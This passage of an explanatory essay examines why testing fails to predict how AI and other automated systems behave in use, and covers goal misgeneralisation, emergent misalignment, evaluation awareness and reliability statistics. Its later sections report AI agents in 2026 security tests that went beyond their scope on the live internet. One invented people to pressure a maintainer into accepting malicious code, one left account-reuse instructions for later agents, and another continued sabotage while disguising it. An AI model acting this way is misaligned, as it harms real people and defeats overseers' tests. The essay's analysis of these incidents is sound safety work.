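Language models can vary much more between training runs. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) describes 100 copies of one pretrained language model, BERT, that were each fine-tuned, or trained further on a smaller, specialised set of examples, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small final component. All 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test. They scored anywhere from 0% to 66.2% on pairs such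 as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the second sentence doesn't follow from the first and guessing would have given 50%. A copy can do well on the standard test by using the rule that a sentence follows if all its words appear in the other one, but that rule gives the wrong answer on every swapped pair.

*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (Yang and Park, 2026) found the same pattern in pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from a large body of text. Yang and Park pretrained 278 small models on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them, without supplying the cities' coordinates. The models differed only in their random seeds, and their final losses fell within a 5% band. Yang and Park then trained each model to work out the angle between two lines joining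 pairs of cities. In each training example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere.

On new examples of that kind, the median model scored 89%. On examples that mixed the two groups of cities, the models' best scores ranged from 7% to 50%. Choosing the models with the lowest pretraining loss worked about as well as choosing at random. Of the 27 with the lowest loss, only two were among the 15 that scored at least 30% on the mixed examples. These are tiny models in an artificial world, so the figures don't carry over to the invoice agent's language model. But developers who rely on loss and accuracy on familiar examples, as they often do, can miss a sevenfold difference in accuracy on mixed ones.

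### A capable agent with the wrong goal

A system in new conditions may stop working, which people tend to notice. It may instead keep its skills but use them for something its designers didn't intend, which Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) call goal misgeneralisation in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" is best known for its example of CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character avoids enemies and obstacles on its way to a coin. The researchers trained an agent by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the policy to earn more reward, and rewarded it only for reaching the coin. In training, the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, so getting the coin and running to the right earned the same reward. In tests with the coin elsewhere, the agent still got past the obstacles competently, but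 it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

This failure appeared with several different random seeds, so it wasn't due to luck. Running right appears to be easier to learn than finding a coin. Retraining the agent and comparing the copies would not have exposed the problem, because the copies had learned the same wrong goal.

Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find it anywhere. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes the danger more generally in terms of $\alpha$, the share of training situations in which the intended goal and its rival require different behaviour, and $\beta$, the same share once the system is in use. The wrong goal is most likely to survive training when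 $\alpha$ is close to zero, and it matters most when $\beta$ is close to one.

In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It usually went to the gem, which suggests that it had learned to seek the colour rather than the shape. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) repeated this in a simpler maze with over 1,000 agents. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a green line, many agents went to the line and others to the gem, although they differed only in their random seeds.

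"Colour or shape" was partly the wrong question, because the agents' input consists of separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow shows up in both red and green. An agent can find a yellow line through either channel, and one that relies on green will also find a green line. This accounts for only part of the variation, since an agent's choice between a green and a red line explained 56% of the variance in its choice between the gem and the red line. The researchers started with two reasonable categories, colour and shape, that didn't quite match what the agents had learned, which is a small case of ontological uncertainty.

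### Narrow training with broad effects

In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant answering coding requests with insecure code without mentioning the flaw. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, and some praised harming people. The original model gave no misaligned answers to the same questions. The researchers called this effect emergent misalignment.

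Two controls narrowed down the cause. Fine-tuning on secure code didn't produce the effect, and fine-tuning on insecure code didn't either when the user in the examples had asked for it for a computer security class. So insecure code was not enough by itself, and the assistant's apparent deception of the user also mattered. The original examples fit the rule "write insecure code", but they also fit "act against the user's interests", which applies far beyond programming.

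Experts surveyed before publication found the result highly unexpected, according to Turner and colleagues, who built improved versions of the experiment later in 2025.

Follow-up work found the effect outside code too. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three models, each fine-tuned on a single field. Each model answered 168 questions from outside its field eight times, and the answers were misaligned 26.8% of the time for the medical model, 34.5% for the finance model and 27.3% for the sport model. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) found a similar effect in reward models, which score other models' answers during training. After training on 1,000 pairs of answers from one field, with the harmful answer marked as better, the reward models also favoured harmful answers to general questions. This didn't happen in a control that used 1,000 pairs of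 sound medical answers, with the politer answer marked as better.

It is less clear which data are harmless. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on real answers from an online chemistry forum. The most downvoted answers caused more broad misalignment than the most popular ones, but the popular ones also caused some. Part of the effect may therefore come from the models losing their earlier safety training, whatever the new examples contain.

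Zhang and colleagues also tested how much of the effect could be predicted. Misalignment usually rose as the loss on the narrow examples fell, and changing the training schedule didn't produce a model that learned the narrow task equally well but behaved clearly better elsewhere. They then recorded the model's internal activity on each test question before fine-tuning. A simple statistical model based on these records explained 20–50% of the variation across questions in how well aligned the answers were after fine-tuning. This is an improvement on the experts' predictions, since the effect had surprised them, but it came only after researchers knew that the effect existed and what to measure.

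If a supplier fine-tuned the invoice agent's model on a firm's old payment records, and a dishonest clerk had padded some of them, the supplier would afterwards need to check how the agent writes emails and handles files, as well as the payments it makes.

### Inductive bias and broad data

Trained systems nevertheless behave far more regularly than Goodman's puzzle might suggest. Every learning method has an inductive bias, a tendency to arrive at some of the rules that fit the data and not others. Without this bias it could not generalise, because for any new case, some rules that fit the old data give opposite answers. Anyone who knows a method's bias can use it to predict what a system trained that way will do.

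Much of what language models learn hardly depends on the random seed. *PolyPythias* (2025) compared fifty pretraining runs and found that models of the same size had similar accuracy, except for two runs whose loss had jumped suddenly during training. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) tested 34 grammatical phenomena under 96 training set-ups, with three seeds each. The median gap between the best and worst seed was 0.02 on a learning score from 0 to 1. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) found that the word predictions of larger models with different seeds grew more alike again late in training, while those of smaller models never did. The models also agreed more on common words than on rare ones.

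These results are compatible with underspecification, because they mostly concern material that is common in the training data. McCoy and colleagues' 100 copies also agreed on most of the standard test, and even on the special test they varied widely in only one of six main categories.

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) provides stronger evidence because it covers new conditions. Brown and Young trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular colours and shapes in mazes, some with one goal and others with two in succession. They then offered each agent every possible pair from a set of 24 objects, half of which had a colour or shape that no agent had met in training. Nothing in the training determined these choices, but they were still fairly consistent. The researchers used some of each agent's choices to give every object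 a score. In 89.7% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. Goals from the first stage of training also persisted after the second. Brown and Young built a simple model of these effects that predicts an agent's choices from its training history, including for kinds of training that they hadn't used to fit the model.

In their mazes, shape usually mattered more than colour, whereas Langosco and colleagues' agent had followed colour. Both teams used the same general type of network, so the bias depends on details such as the colours and backgrounds in the pictures. The bias is consistent enough to measure, but the measurement may hold only for a similar set-up.

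Broad training data help because they contain cases in which the rival rules disagree. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) describes models that could solve their training examples either by learning an abstract rule or by memorising which symbols usually filled which roles in it. When the researchers swapped the symbols' roles, models trained on strongly biased data with only 100 symbols failed. Models trained with more symbols still answered correctly, however biased their training data.

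More data don't remove every ambiguity, though. D'Amour and colleagues also tested BiT, a larger classifier pretrained on some 300 million images. It scored 55.5% on the pixelated pictures, and the standard deviation between copies was 0.8 points, compared with 2.4 for ResNet-50. But on pictures with altered contrast, its copies varied more than ResNet-50's (1.9 points against 0.8), even though the BiT copies all started from the same pretrained network.

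### Telling a regular generalisation from a fragile one

The most direct evidence comes from cases in which the rival rules would produce different behaviour. A few CoinRun levels with the coin in the middle would have revealed which goal the agent had learned. Thousands more levels with the coin at the end would not have helped, just as tests in one condition revealed nothing about the other in Young's example. For the car, engineers could show the network the same stationary lorry with and without its shadow, but only if someone had first thought that the shadow might matter.

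Retraining with new seeds shows whether the data and method determine the behaviour or leave it to chance. Developers should look at every result, because an average can mislead. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes a task on which some runs succeed and others fail, so the average describes neither group. Some of the apparent variation between runs may also be noise from a small test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each. The smaller model's error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 points between runs, but this would have been only about 0.21 with an unlimited supply of similar test questions. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so nearly all of its variation reflected real differences between runs.

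A few retrainings will probably also miss rare outcomes. Among 512 agents that differed only in their seeds, Ramanauskas and Şimşek found only one that was highly capable and strongly favoured a white gem over a yellow line. A developer who trained ten agents would have had about a 98% chance of missing such an agent. For the largest models, even ten full training runs would be far too expensive. Retraining also tests the training procedure rather than the particular set of weights in the deployed system, so those weights need their own tests.

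Evidence from inside the network can help distinguish models that behave alike. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) cites a finding that McCoy and colleagues' copies fall into two groups, those that used grammar and those that merely matched words, with weights in separate low-loss regions. When Yang and Park trained two poor models to copy a good model's internal representation of the cities, accuracy on the mixed examples rose to 28% and 27%. Training them to copy the good model's outputs instead left accuracy at about 7%. This is good evidence that the representation causes the difference in accuracy between the good and poor models.

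Using such evidence to pick out a good model in advance is harder. Yang and Park also tried a simple measurement of each model's representation before fine-tuning. The top tenth of models by this measure included 7 of the 15 good ones, far more than expected by chance, but most of the models in that tenth were still poor.

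## Systems that change after testing or respond to being tested

Even a test of the exact weights that a developer releases describes the system only as it was during the test. Suppose the invoice agent makes 3 errors on 1,000 test invoices. Its owner can expect about 3 errors per 1,000 in use if the test results and later results are independent and identically distributed, meaning that no result influences another and all come from the same probability distribution. These conditions can fail because the system learns, people or other agents react to it, or it recognises the test, and a larger test of the same kind doesn't help in any of these cases.

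### Learning, memory and long contexts

A system that learns online goes on training after release, with a small change to its weights after each new example:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\nabla \ell(w_t; z_t),$$

where $w_t$ stands for the weights at step $t$, $z_t$ for the newest example and $\eta$ for the size of the step. The tests measured $w_0$. After a thousand updates the system has a policy that nobody has tested, and which policy it is depends on the examples it happened to meet and on their order. New training can also damage old skills, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A car that goes on learning through a snowy winter might get worse at dry roads, and nobody would notice until spring.

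Such a system also partly selects the examples it learns from. If the invoice agent learns which suppliers to trust and withholds payment from the others, it may never learn which of them were honest.

Freezing the weights removes this problem but leaves memory and context. Let $s$ be everything the agent brings to an invoice apart from the invoice itself, such as saved notes and earlier messages, and let $p(s)$ be its chance of an error in that state. Tests that always start with an empty memory estimate $p(s_0)$. The owner's expected error rate over $T$ invoices is

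$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p(s_t).$$

Suppose a clerk tells the agent not to confirm one supplier's new bank details, and the agent saves the note "no need to confirm changes of bank details". The agent may now pay whoever sends the next fraudulent email. The test results still correctly describe the agent with an empty memory, but the results in use no longer have the same distribution. They aren't independent either, because one bad note can cause a series of errors.

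A long conversation can have a similar effect within an hour. On 13 November 2026, the AI company Anthropic published a paper criticising safety tests that give a model a single prompt and count how often it refuses. According to Business Standard, the paper's example is a user who gradually presents a romance scam as an attempt to help a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question may look harmless on its own, but together they reveal an intention to target vulnerable people. Anthropic recommends having a second model play the user and respond to the tested model's answers. The tested model fails if any of its answers is inappropriate.

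Tests that use whole conversations find more failures than tests that use isolated prompts, partly because a longer conversation gives the model more chances to fail. A model that answers 1% of isolated prompts badly would give at least one bad answer in about 18% of twenty-turn conversations ($1 - 0.99^{20}$) if its answers were independent. A user who adapts to the answers can raise that figure, and testing more isolated prompts will not show by how much. Failure rates are comparable only between conversations of similar length.

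The paper also criticises refusal rates as a measure. A model that refuses every question about suicide would score well, yet a person in distress may need sympathy and directions to human help.

### Surroundings that respond

People learn how a new system behaves and change what they do. Once drivers notice that the motorway car always brakes when somebody cuts in, some of them will cut in more often. The engineers tested the car among drivers who hadn't learned this yet, and assumed that the distribution of situations it meets doesn't depend on how it behaves.

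Juan Perdomo and colleagues formalised the problem in *Performative Prediction* (2020). A prediction is performative if using it changes the outcomes it is about. They write $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the distribution of data that results when people use a model with parameters $\theta$, and define the model's performative risk as its average loss on the data that it brings about:

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\big[\ell(Z; \theta)\big].$$

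Tests before release measure the average loss on a different distribution, the one that existed under the previous system or under human drivers alone.

Suppose the car predicts how many times per 100 km other drivers will cut in, and leaves a longer gap the more often it expects this. More drivers cut in when the gap is longer, so with a prediction of $\theta$ the true average is $2 + 0.5\,\theta$. Before release, drivers cut in twice per 100 km, so the engineers release the car with a prediction of 2, and the average rises to 3. They retrain it on the new data to predict 3, and the average rises to 3.5. The error halves with each retraining, and the prediction and the true average both approach 4.

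Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if retraining it on the data that result from its use leaves it unchanged. They proved that repeated retraining converges to a stable model if the loss is well behaved and the data respond weakly enough to the model. In the example, this means that each additional predicted cut-in must lead to less than one additional real one. If it led to 1.2, each round of retraining would increase the error. Even a stable model may be undesirable, since the car in the example ends up correctly predicting that drivers will cut in twice as often as they used to.

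A small trial can miss these effects, because drivers won't change their habits for twenty cars on a long motorway but might for twenty thousand. Criminals have more reason to adapt than drivers do. If thousands of firms use the same invoice agent, it becomes worth a fraudster's time to find out which emails get past it.

### Agents that affect one another

Automated agents can react to each other faster than people can notice. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen described two Amazon booksellers that seem to have let programs price the same out-of-print textbook. One program set its price at 0.9983 times its rival's, just low enough to be cheaper, and the other at about 1.27 times its rival's. Each rule gives a sensible price when the rival's price is fixed, but together they raised both prices by about 27% a day. The more expensive copy went from about \$2.2 million to \$23.7 million in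 ten days.

Cars can have the same problem. George Gunter and colleagues (2019) studied seven car models with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead. They fitted a mathematical model to each car's behaviour, using data from more than 1,200 miles of driving in total, and concluded that all seven were "string unstable", meaning that a change in speed would grow as it passed down a line of such cars. If each car amplifies the change by 5%, a test with one car following another will hardly show it, but after fifty cars the change will be more than eleven times as large.

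Testing systems one at a time assumes what statisticians call no interference, meaning that the result for one unit doesn't depend on what other units do. If a hundred cars misread the same new road sign, engineers can find the fault by examining any one of them. They can't find a traffic wave by examining one car, because the wave arises only when cars drive together.

### Recognising a test

Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected official emissions tests and only then ran the full emission controls. In 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency said the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides in normal driving. The regulators had assumed that testing a car doesn't change how it runs. Volkswagen's engineers programmed the cars to do this deliberately, but a language model may learn to distinguish tests from real work without anybody intending it,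 an ability called evaluation awareness. Tests often contain clues, such as invented company names or an oddly convenient opportunity to misbehave.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Joe Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to tell tests from real use in a set of 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, meaning it had an 83% chance of rating a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing would score 0.5, and the human baseline was 0.92. Both models and people did better on transcripts of agents at work than on chats. The study shows that models can make this distinction when asked, but not that they consider the question unprompted or act on the answer.

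Bronson Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI (2025) provided evidence that models behave differently when they are aware of being tested. They trained OpenAI's o3 model to apply written rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a restriction. Across 26 kinds of test, its rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test, and experiments on that reasoning showed that covert actions became rarer when the models were aware of this and more common when they weren't. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in use, but these experiments can't show how much because every case in them was a test.

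In the 2026 studies, the problem was partly the reverse, because models behaved badly after concluding that nothing around them was real. In September, Anthropic analysed incidents in which its models had reached real systems during security exercises. The prompts had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. One of the models, Claude Mythos 5, repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence to the contrary.

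Anthropic then built a simulated version of such an exercise. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and the newer models Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. The newer models took harmful actions only after their output correctly described the environment as simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about drawing conclusions about real systems from these figures.

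The cause of the lower rates is also unclear. Anthropic suspects that changes to its training reduced the biased reasoning behind such actions. But XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that, after further tests in October, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of their training or because they recognised that they were being tested.

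If a model does harm only after describing its surroundings as simulated, the rate of harm in use depends on how often it describes real systems that way. The model's own statements are poor evidence of how often this happens. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of its actions one at a time, without the history of the run, the copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. Mythos 5 was also more likely to acknowledge possible harm when Anthropic told it that no outside observer would see the answer. Asking the model about its behaviour is therefore also a test that can affect the result.

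Good behaviour in a test can have other explanations too. In a study of whether models sabotage research, AISI noted that a sophisticated model might sabotage research only when confident of success, and that the study's methods might not detect this.

### AISI's tests in July 2026

Several of these problems occurred together in a test that AISI ran in July 2026. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the purpose was to compare two simulated computer networks by having agents look for a protected piece of data in them. AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. Combining these figures with the count of affected Mythos 5 runs in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the following breakdown:

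| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| **All** | **122** | **10 (8%)** | **19** |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure a maintainer who had to approve it. The maintainer refused. AISI's security team noticed unusual network traffic on 28 July and stopped the tests within about an hour. AISI has found no resulting harm.

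The conditions were unusual because AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters to measure the most the models could do. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the task without going beyond its scope. This only partly explains the unsanctioned actions, because other agents took such actions even though they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

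The runs were also not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left. Because some agents worked in an environment that an earlier one had changed, an analyst who treated the 8% as a rate from 122 independent runs would overstate how well it predicts the next run.

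AISI wrote that the activity reached "an extent and severity we did not anticipate". It had given the agents internet access to download tools and hadn't expected them to use it against people. It hadn't told them not to, because this had not seemed necessary for models with safety training. Only a month earlier, Anthropic (2026) had corrected the summary of its report on Mythos 5, changing the model's alignment risk from "low" to "very low". One incident with the safety filters off doesn't refute that overall judgement, but in its September analysis of the other incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that its checks before release had not revealed misalignment this severe.

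In *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, Stokel-Walker quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who did not find the behaviour surprising: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Mitchell points out that AI systems have long found shortcuts that achieve the stated goal in ways their designers didn't intend. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, thinks the behaviour may be hard to eliminate, since it keeps appearing at companies that have every incentive to prevent it.

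Mitchell's argument supports the coarse prediction that some agent would eventually go outside its task. It helps much less with predicting what an agent would do there, which is what AISI needed to predict. That part of the ignorance was ontological, because if nobody had listed "deceives a stranger under a false name" among the possible outcomes, no number of successful runs would have produced an estimate of its probability.

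Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* describes another failure of foresight that happened the same month. OpenAI models in an internal test got past controls meant to keep them off the internet, and an agent reached internal data at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### Replaying the attack

On 23 October, AISI and Anthropic published separate studies of how Mythos 5 came to attack the software project. AISI (2026) explained that the question matters beyond testing because people increasingly give models long tasks without supervision.

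Anthropic's researchers used replays, in which they restore the record of a run up to a chosen point, let the model continue from there, and repeat this many times. They can also edit the record first to see whether a particular piece of evidence changes what the model does. Kumari reports that Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of replays from one point in the original run. Three other models did so in 0–13% of replays under similar conditions.

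Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that the rate fell from 83% to 13% when the researchers added an explicit warning to the model's notes, before the attack, that its actions could harm real people. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in only 2% of replays, and in 5% when the researchers inserted evidence that it was dealing with real developers. Anthropic called this "momentum". After several steps, the model's own progress notes described the plan as already proven sound, so in-context adaptation had made it harder to stop.

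*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports AISI's results. AISI built simulated copies of the exercise, gave the model a standard summary of its work so far, and either let it continue or asked it whether going ahead would do harm. Mythos 5 frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5.

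The two studies seem to disagree about warnings. According to The Indian Express, AISI edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, and the attack rate didn't fall. Kumari adds that the model was also told its actions could cause harm, and that it often acknowledged the risk and still went ahead. The different set-ups may explain the disagreement, since Anthropic replayed the original run, while AISI used simulated copies of the exercise and a standard summary. Trying both edits from the same point would help settle the disagreement.

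The surprise came more from ignorance than from chance. A language model picks its words partly at random, but Mythos 5 attacked in 83% of the replays from that point, while the three other models usually did something else. Mythos 5 presumably had this tendency before July too, but nobody knew about it. Chance still played some part, because 17% of the replays didn't lead to an attack, and luck may have helped to determine which runs reached that point.

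Replays can also show that a good result was lucky. In one of the incidents that Anthropic analysed in September, an internal research model identified its target as real and stopped. When Anthropic replayed the run, the model carried on attacking in most cases, so the original run alone would have made it look more reliable than it was.

The 83% is the chance of an attack from a starting point that Anthropic took from a run it already knew had led to one, so it does not measure how often Mythos 5 attacks people in use or in tests. If only one of the model's 43 runs had reached that state, an 83% chance from there would amount to an attack in about 2% of runs. Researchers call the use of the same data to select an effect and to measure it circular analysis. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) took explicit measures against this when estimating how 12 features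 of a situation affect models' unsanctioned behaviour.

The comparison with the other models has a similar weakness. They were continuing from a history that Mythos 5 had written, and might never have reached that state on their own. The 0–13% result shows that they would usually not take this step from that state, but their own histories may lead to bad states that nobody has replayed.

The figures also apply to a version of the system that the public can't use. AISI had switched off the filters that Anthropic adds to its general-release models, and Anthropic says these would have flagged the behaviour. The follow-up experiments took place in controlled conditions, and a model that detected this might have acted differently. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning includes the claim that everything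 is simulated. This is sound advice, because the reasons given for that claim were often poor.

Starting a test partway through a task can reveal behaviour that starting from the beginning does not. IST's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes how AISI tested an earlier model, Mythos Preview, for sabotage. The model didn't sabotage a fresh research task, but when AISI supplied a history in which the sabotage had already begun, the model continued it at twice the rate of its predecessors and often tried to disguise what it was doing.

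Testers still have to think of the right histories and conditions. Before these incidents, Anthropic's tests had never included a security exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. Anthropic has since added one, and thinks its tests probably have other gaps.

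## How much failure-free testing can show

Suppose a system's makers freeze it before testing, nobody adapts to it, and it can't tell a test from real use. A long run of tests without a failure then supports a claim about how often the system will fail in use, but the claim is weaker than many people expect, and strengthening it takes far more testing.

### The basic bound

Let $p$ be the chance that the invoice agent gets a randomly chosen invoice wrong, and assume that the invoices are independent trials. The agent then gets $n$ invoices in a row right with probability $(1-p)^n$. To have confidence $c$ that the failure rate is below $p$, the owner makes the test long enough that an agent with a rate of $p$ would have at most a $1-c$ chance of passing it:

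$$(1-p)^n \le 1-c, \quad\text{so}\quad n \ge \frac{\ln(1-c)}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{-\ln(1-c)}{p}.$$

The approximation holds because $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. For 95% confidence, $-\ln(0.05)$ is about 3, so the test needs about $3/p$ trials without a failure.

To claim with 95% confidence that the agent gets fewer than 1 in 10,000 invoices wrong, the owner therefore needs about 30,000 invoices without an error. A firm that receives 300 a month would take more than eight years to collect them. Even if the claim is true, the agent could still make nearly 100 wrong payments every month if its maker's customers together use it to process a million invoices a month.

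"95% confidence" means that an agent with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 or worse would pass the test at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that there is a 95% chance that the agent's rate is below 1 in 10,000. If a company tests 20 agents that each have a failure rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 invoices, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass, and the company may then advertise that one.

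A system is also likely to pass only if its failure rate is well below the bound. An agent that fails on average once in 20,000 invoices meets the target comfortably but has only a 22% chance of processing 30,000 without an error. At one failure in 100,000, the chance is 74%. If one error occurs, the owner needs about 47,000 invoices in total, with no further errors, to make the same claim.

Raising the required confidence adds far less testing than lowering the target failure rate. According to *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021), the confidence factor $-\ln(1-c)$ rises only from about 3 to about 9 as the accepted chance of error falls from 5% to 0.01%. A target failure rate a hundred times lower requires a hundred times as many tests.

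### Aircraft software and driverless cars

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli showed that statistical testing of such software would take impractically long. For the aircraft standard of about $10^{-9}$ failures per hour, the bound requires 3 billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years on one machine. They also considered running several separately written programs and combining their outputs by vote. This helps a great deal if the programs fail independently, but experiments cannot confirm that they do when failures are so rare.

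Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Suppose an observer starts with no preference among possible failure rates and sees a system run for a time $t$ without failing. Bayes' theorem then gives the chance that it will run for a further time $s$ without failing as

$$\frac{t}{t+s}.$$

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has an even chance of running another 1,000 without one and about a 9% chance of running another 10,000. Past operation alone therefore gives good reason to expect failure-free operation only for a period much shorter than the one already observed.

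For cars, the best-known figures come from Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. In 2016, they calculated that an autonomous fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its fatality rate was no higher than the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years to drive that far.

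Testing for less serious events takes far less driving because they happen more often. The table applies the same bound to the human rates in *Driving to Safety*, a web page that follows Kalra and Paddock's method, and to German motorway figures from *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022).

| Event among human drivers | Average distance between events | Clean distance needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
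| Crash, Germany | 0.28 million km | 0.84 million km |
| Injury, Germany | 1.95 million km | 5.8 million km |
| Severe or fatal accident, German motorways | 12.7 million km | 38 million km |
| Death, United States | 148 million km | 442 million km |
| Death, Germany | 250 million km | 750 million km |

Cars would have to drive about 11.5 million km without a collision to show that they meet a benchmark of one collision every 3.85 million km, which lies between the German figures for injuries and for severe motorway accidents. A hundred cars driving continuously on motorways at 100 km/h could cover the 38 million km needed for the severe-accident benchmark in about five months. The same fleet would need 43 years to show that the cars were a hundred times safer than human drivers.

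Driverless fleets have since covered some of these distances. According to IIHS, a US road safety institute funded by insurers, the driverless taxi company Waymo reported 74,000 driverless miles in Phoenix in 2020 and 20.9 million in 2024. Its 2024 figures for Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles add up to about 39 million miles. Waymo reports 0.29 crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle per million miles, against a human benchmark of 1.61. Over 39 million miles, that would mean about 11 such crashes, compared with 63 at the benchmark rate, and a gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

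The same distance gives little information about deaths. A fleet as dangerous as the average human driver would have about a 65% chance of covering 39 million miles without a death, so doing so would hardly distinguish a much safer fleet from an average one.

The comparison with human drivers also requires care. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* points out that US companies have to report crashes but not mileage. Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, but other companies don't, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. Even for Waymo, researchers first have to adjust for differences between what companies and human drivers report.

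### Conservative Bayesian inference

Littlewood and Strigini's calculation starts from a flat prior, which treats all failure rates as equally plausible. When a test produces few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior, even one that may look neutral. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) gives an example in which an assessor wants to be about 99% sure that software will handle its next 46 tasks correctly. With a flat prior, the assessor needs 4,602 tasks without a failure. Salako and Muhammad then kept only the probabilities that the flat prior gives to three broad ranges of failure rates, and made the beliefs within each range as unfavourable as possible. The requirement rose to 46,861. The difference of about 42,000 tasks comes from the flat prior's exact shape, for which the assessor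 may have had no evidence.

In conservative Bayesian inference, assessors state only the beliefs they can justify. Many priors fit these partial beliefs, and the method uses the one that least supports the claim. If the evidence is enough to support the claim under that prior, it is enough under every prior that fits the stated beliefs.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply the method to cars. Let $X$ be the unknown chance of a fatal event per mile. The assessor wants confidence that $X$ is at most $p$, and believes with probability $\theta$ that the developers have met a stricter engineering target $\varepsilon$. This belief has to come from evidence other than the road test, such as simulations or checks on a simple safety subsystem. After $n$ miles without a death, the lowest confidence consistent with the assessor's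 beliefs is

$$c = \frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}.$$

The worst prior puts all its weight on two failure rates. If the car meets the target, the prior assumes that it only just does, with a rate of $\varepsilon$. If it doesn't, the prior puts the rate only just above $p$, because a car that narrowly misses the required standard is the hardest to catch by testing. Solving for $n$ gives approximately

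$$n \approx \frac{1}{p-\varepsilon}\,\ln\frac{c\,(1-\theta)}{(1-c)\,\theta}.$$

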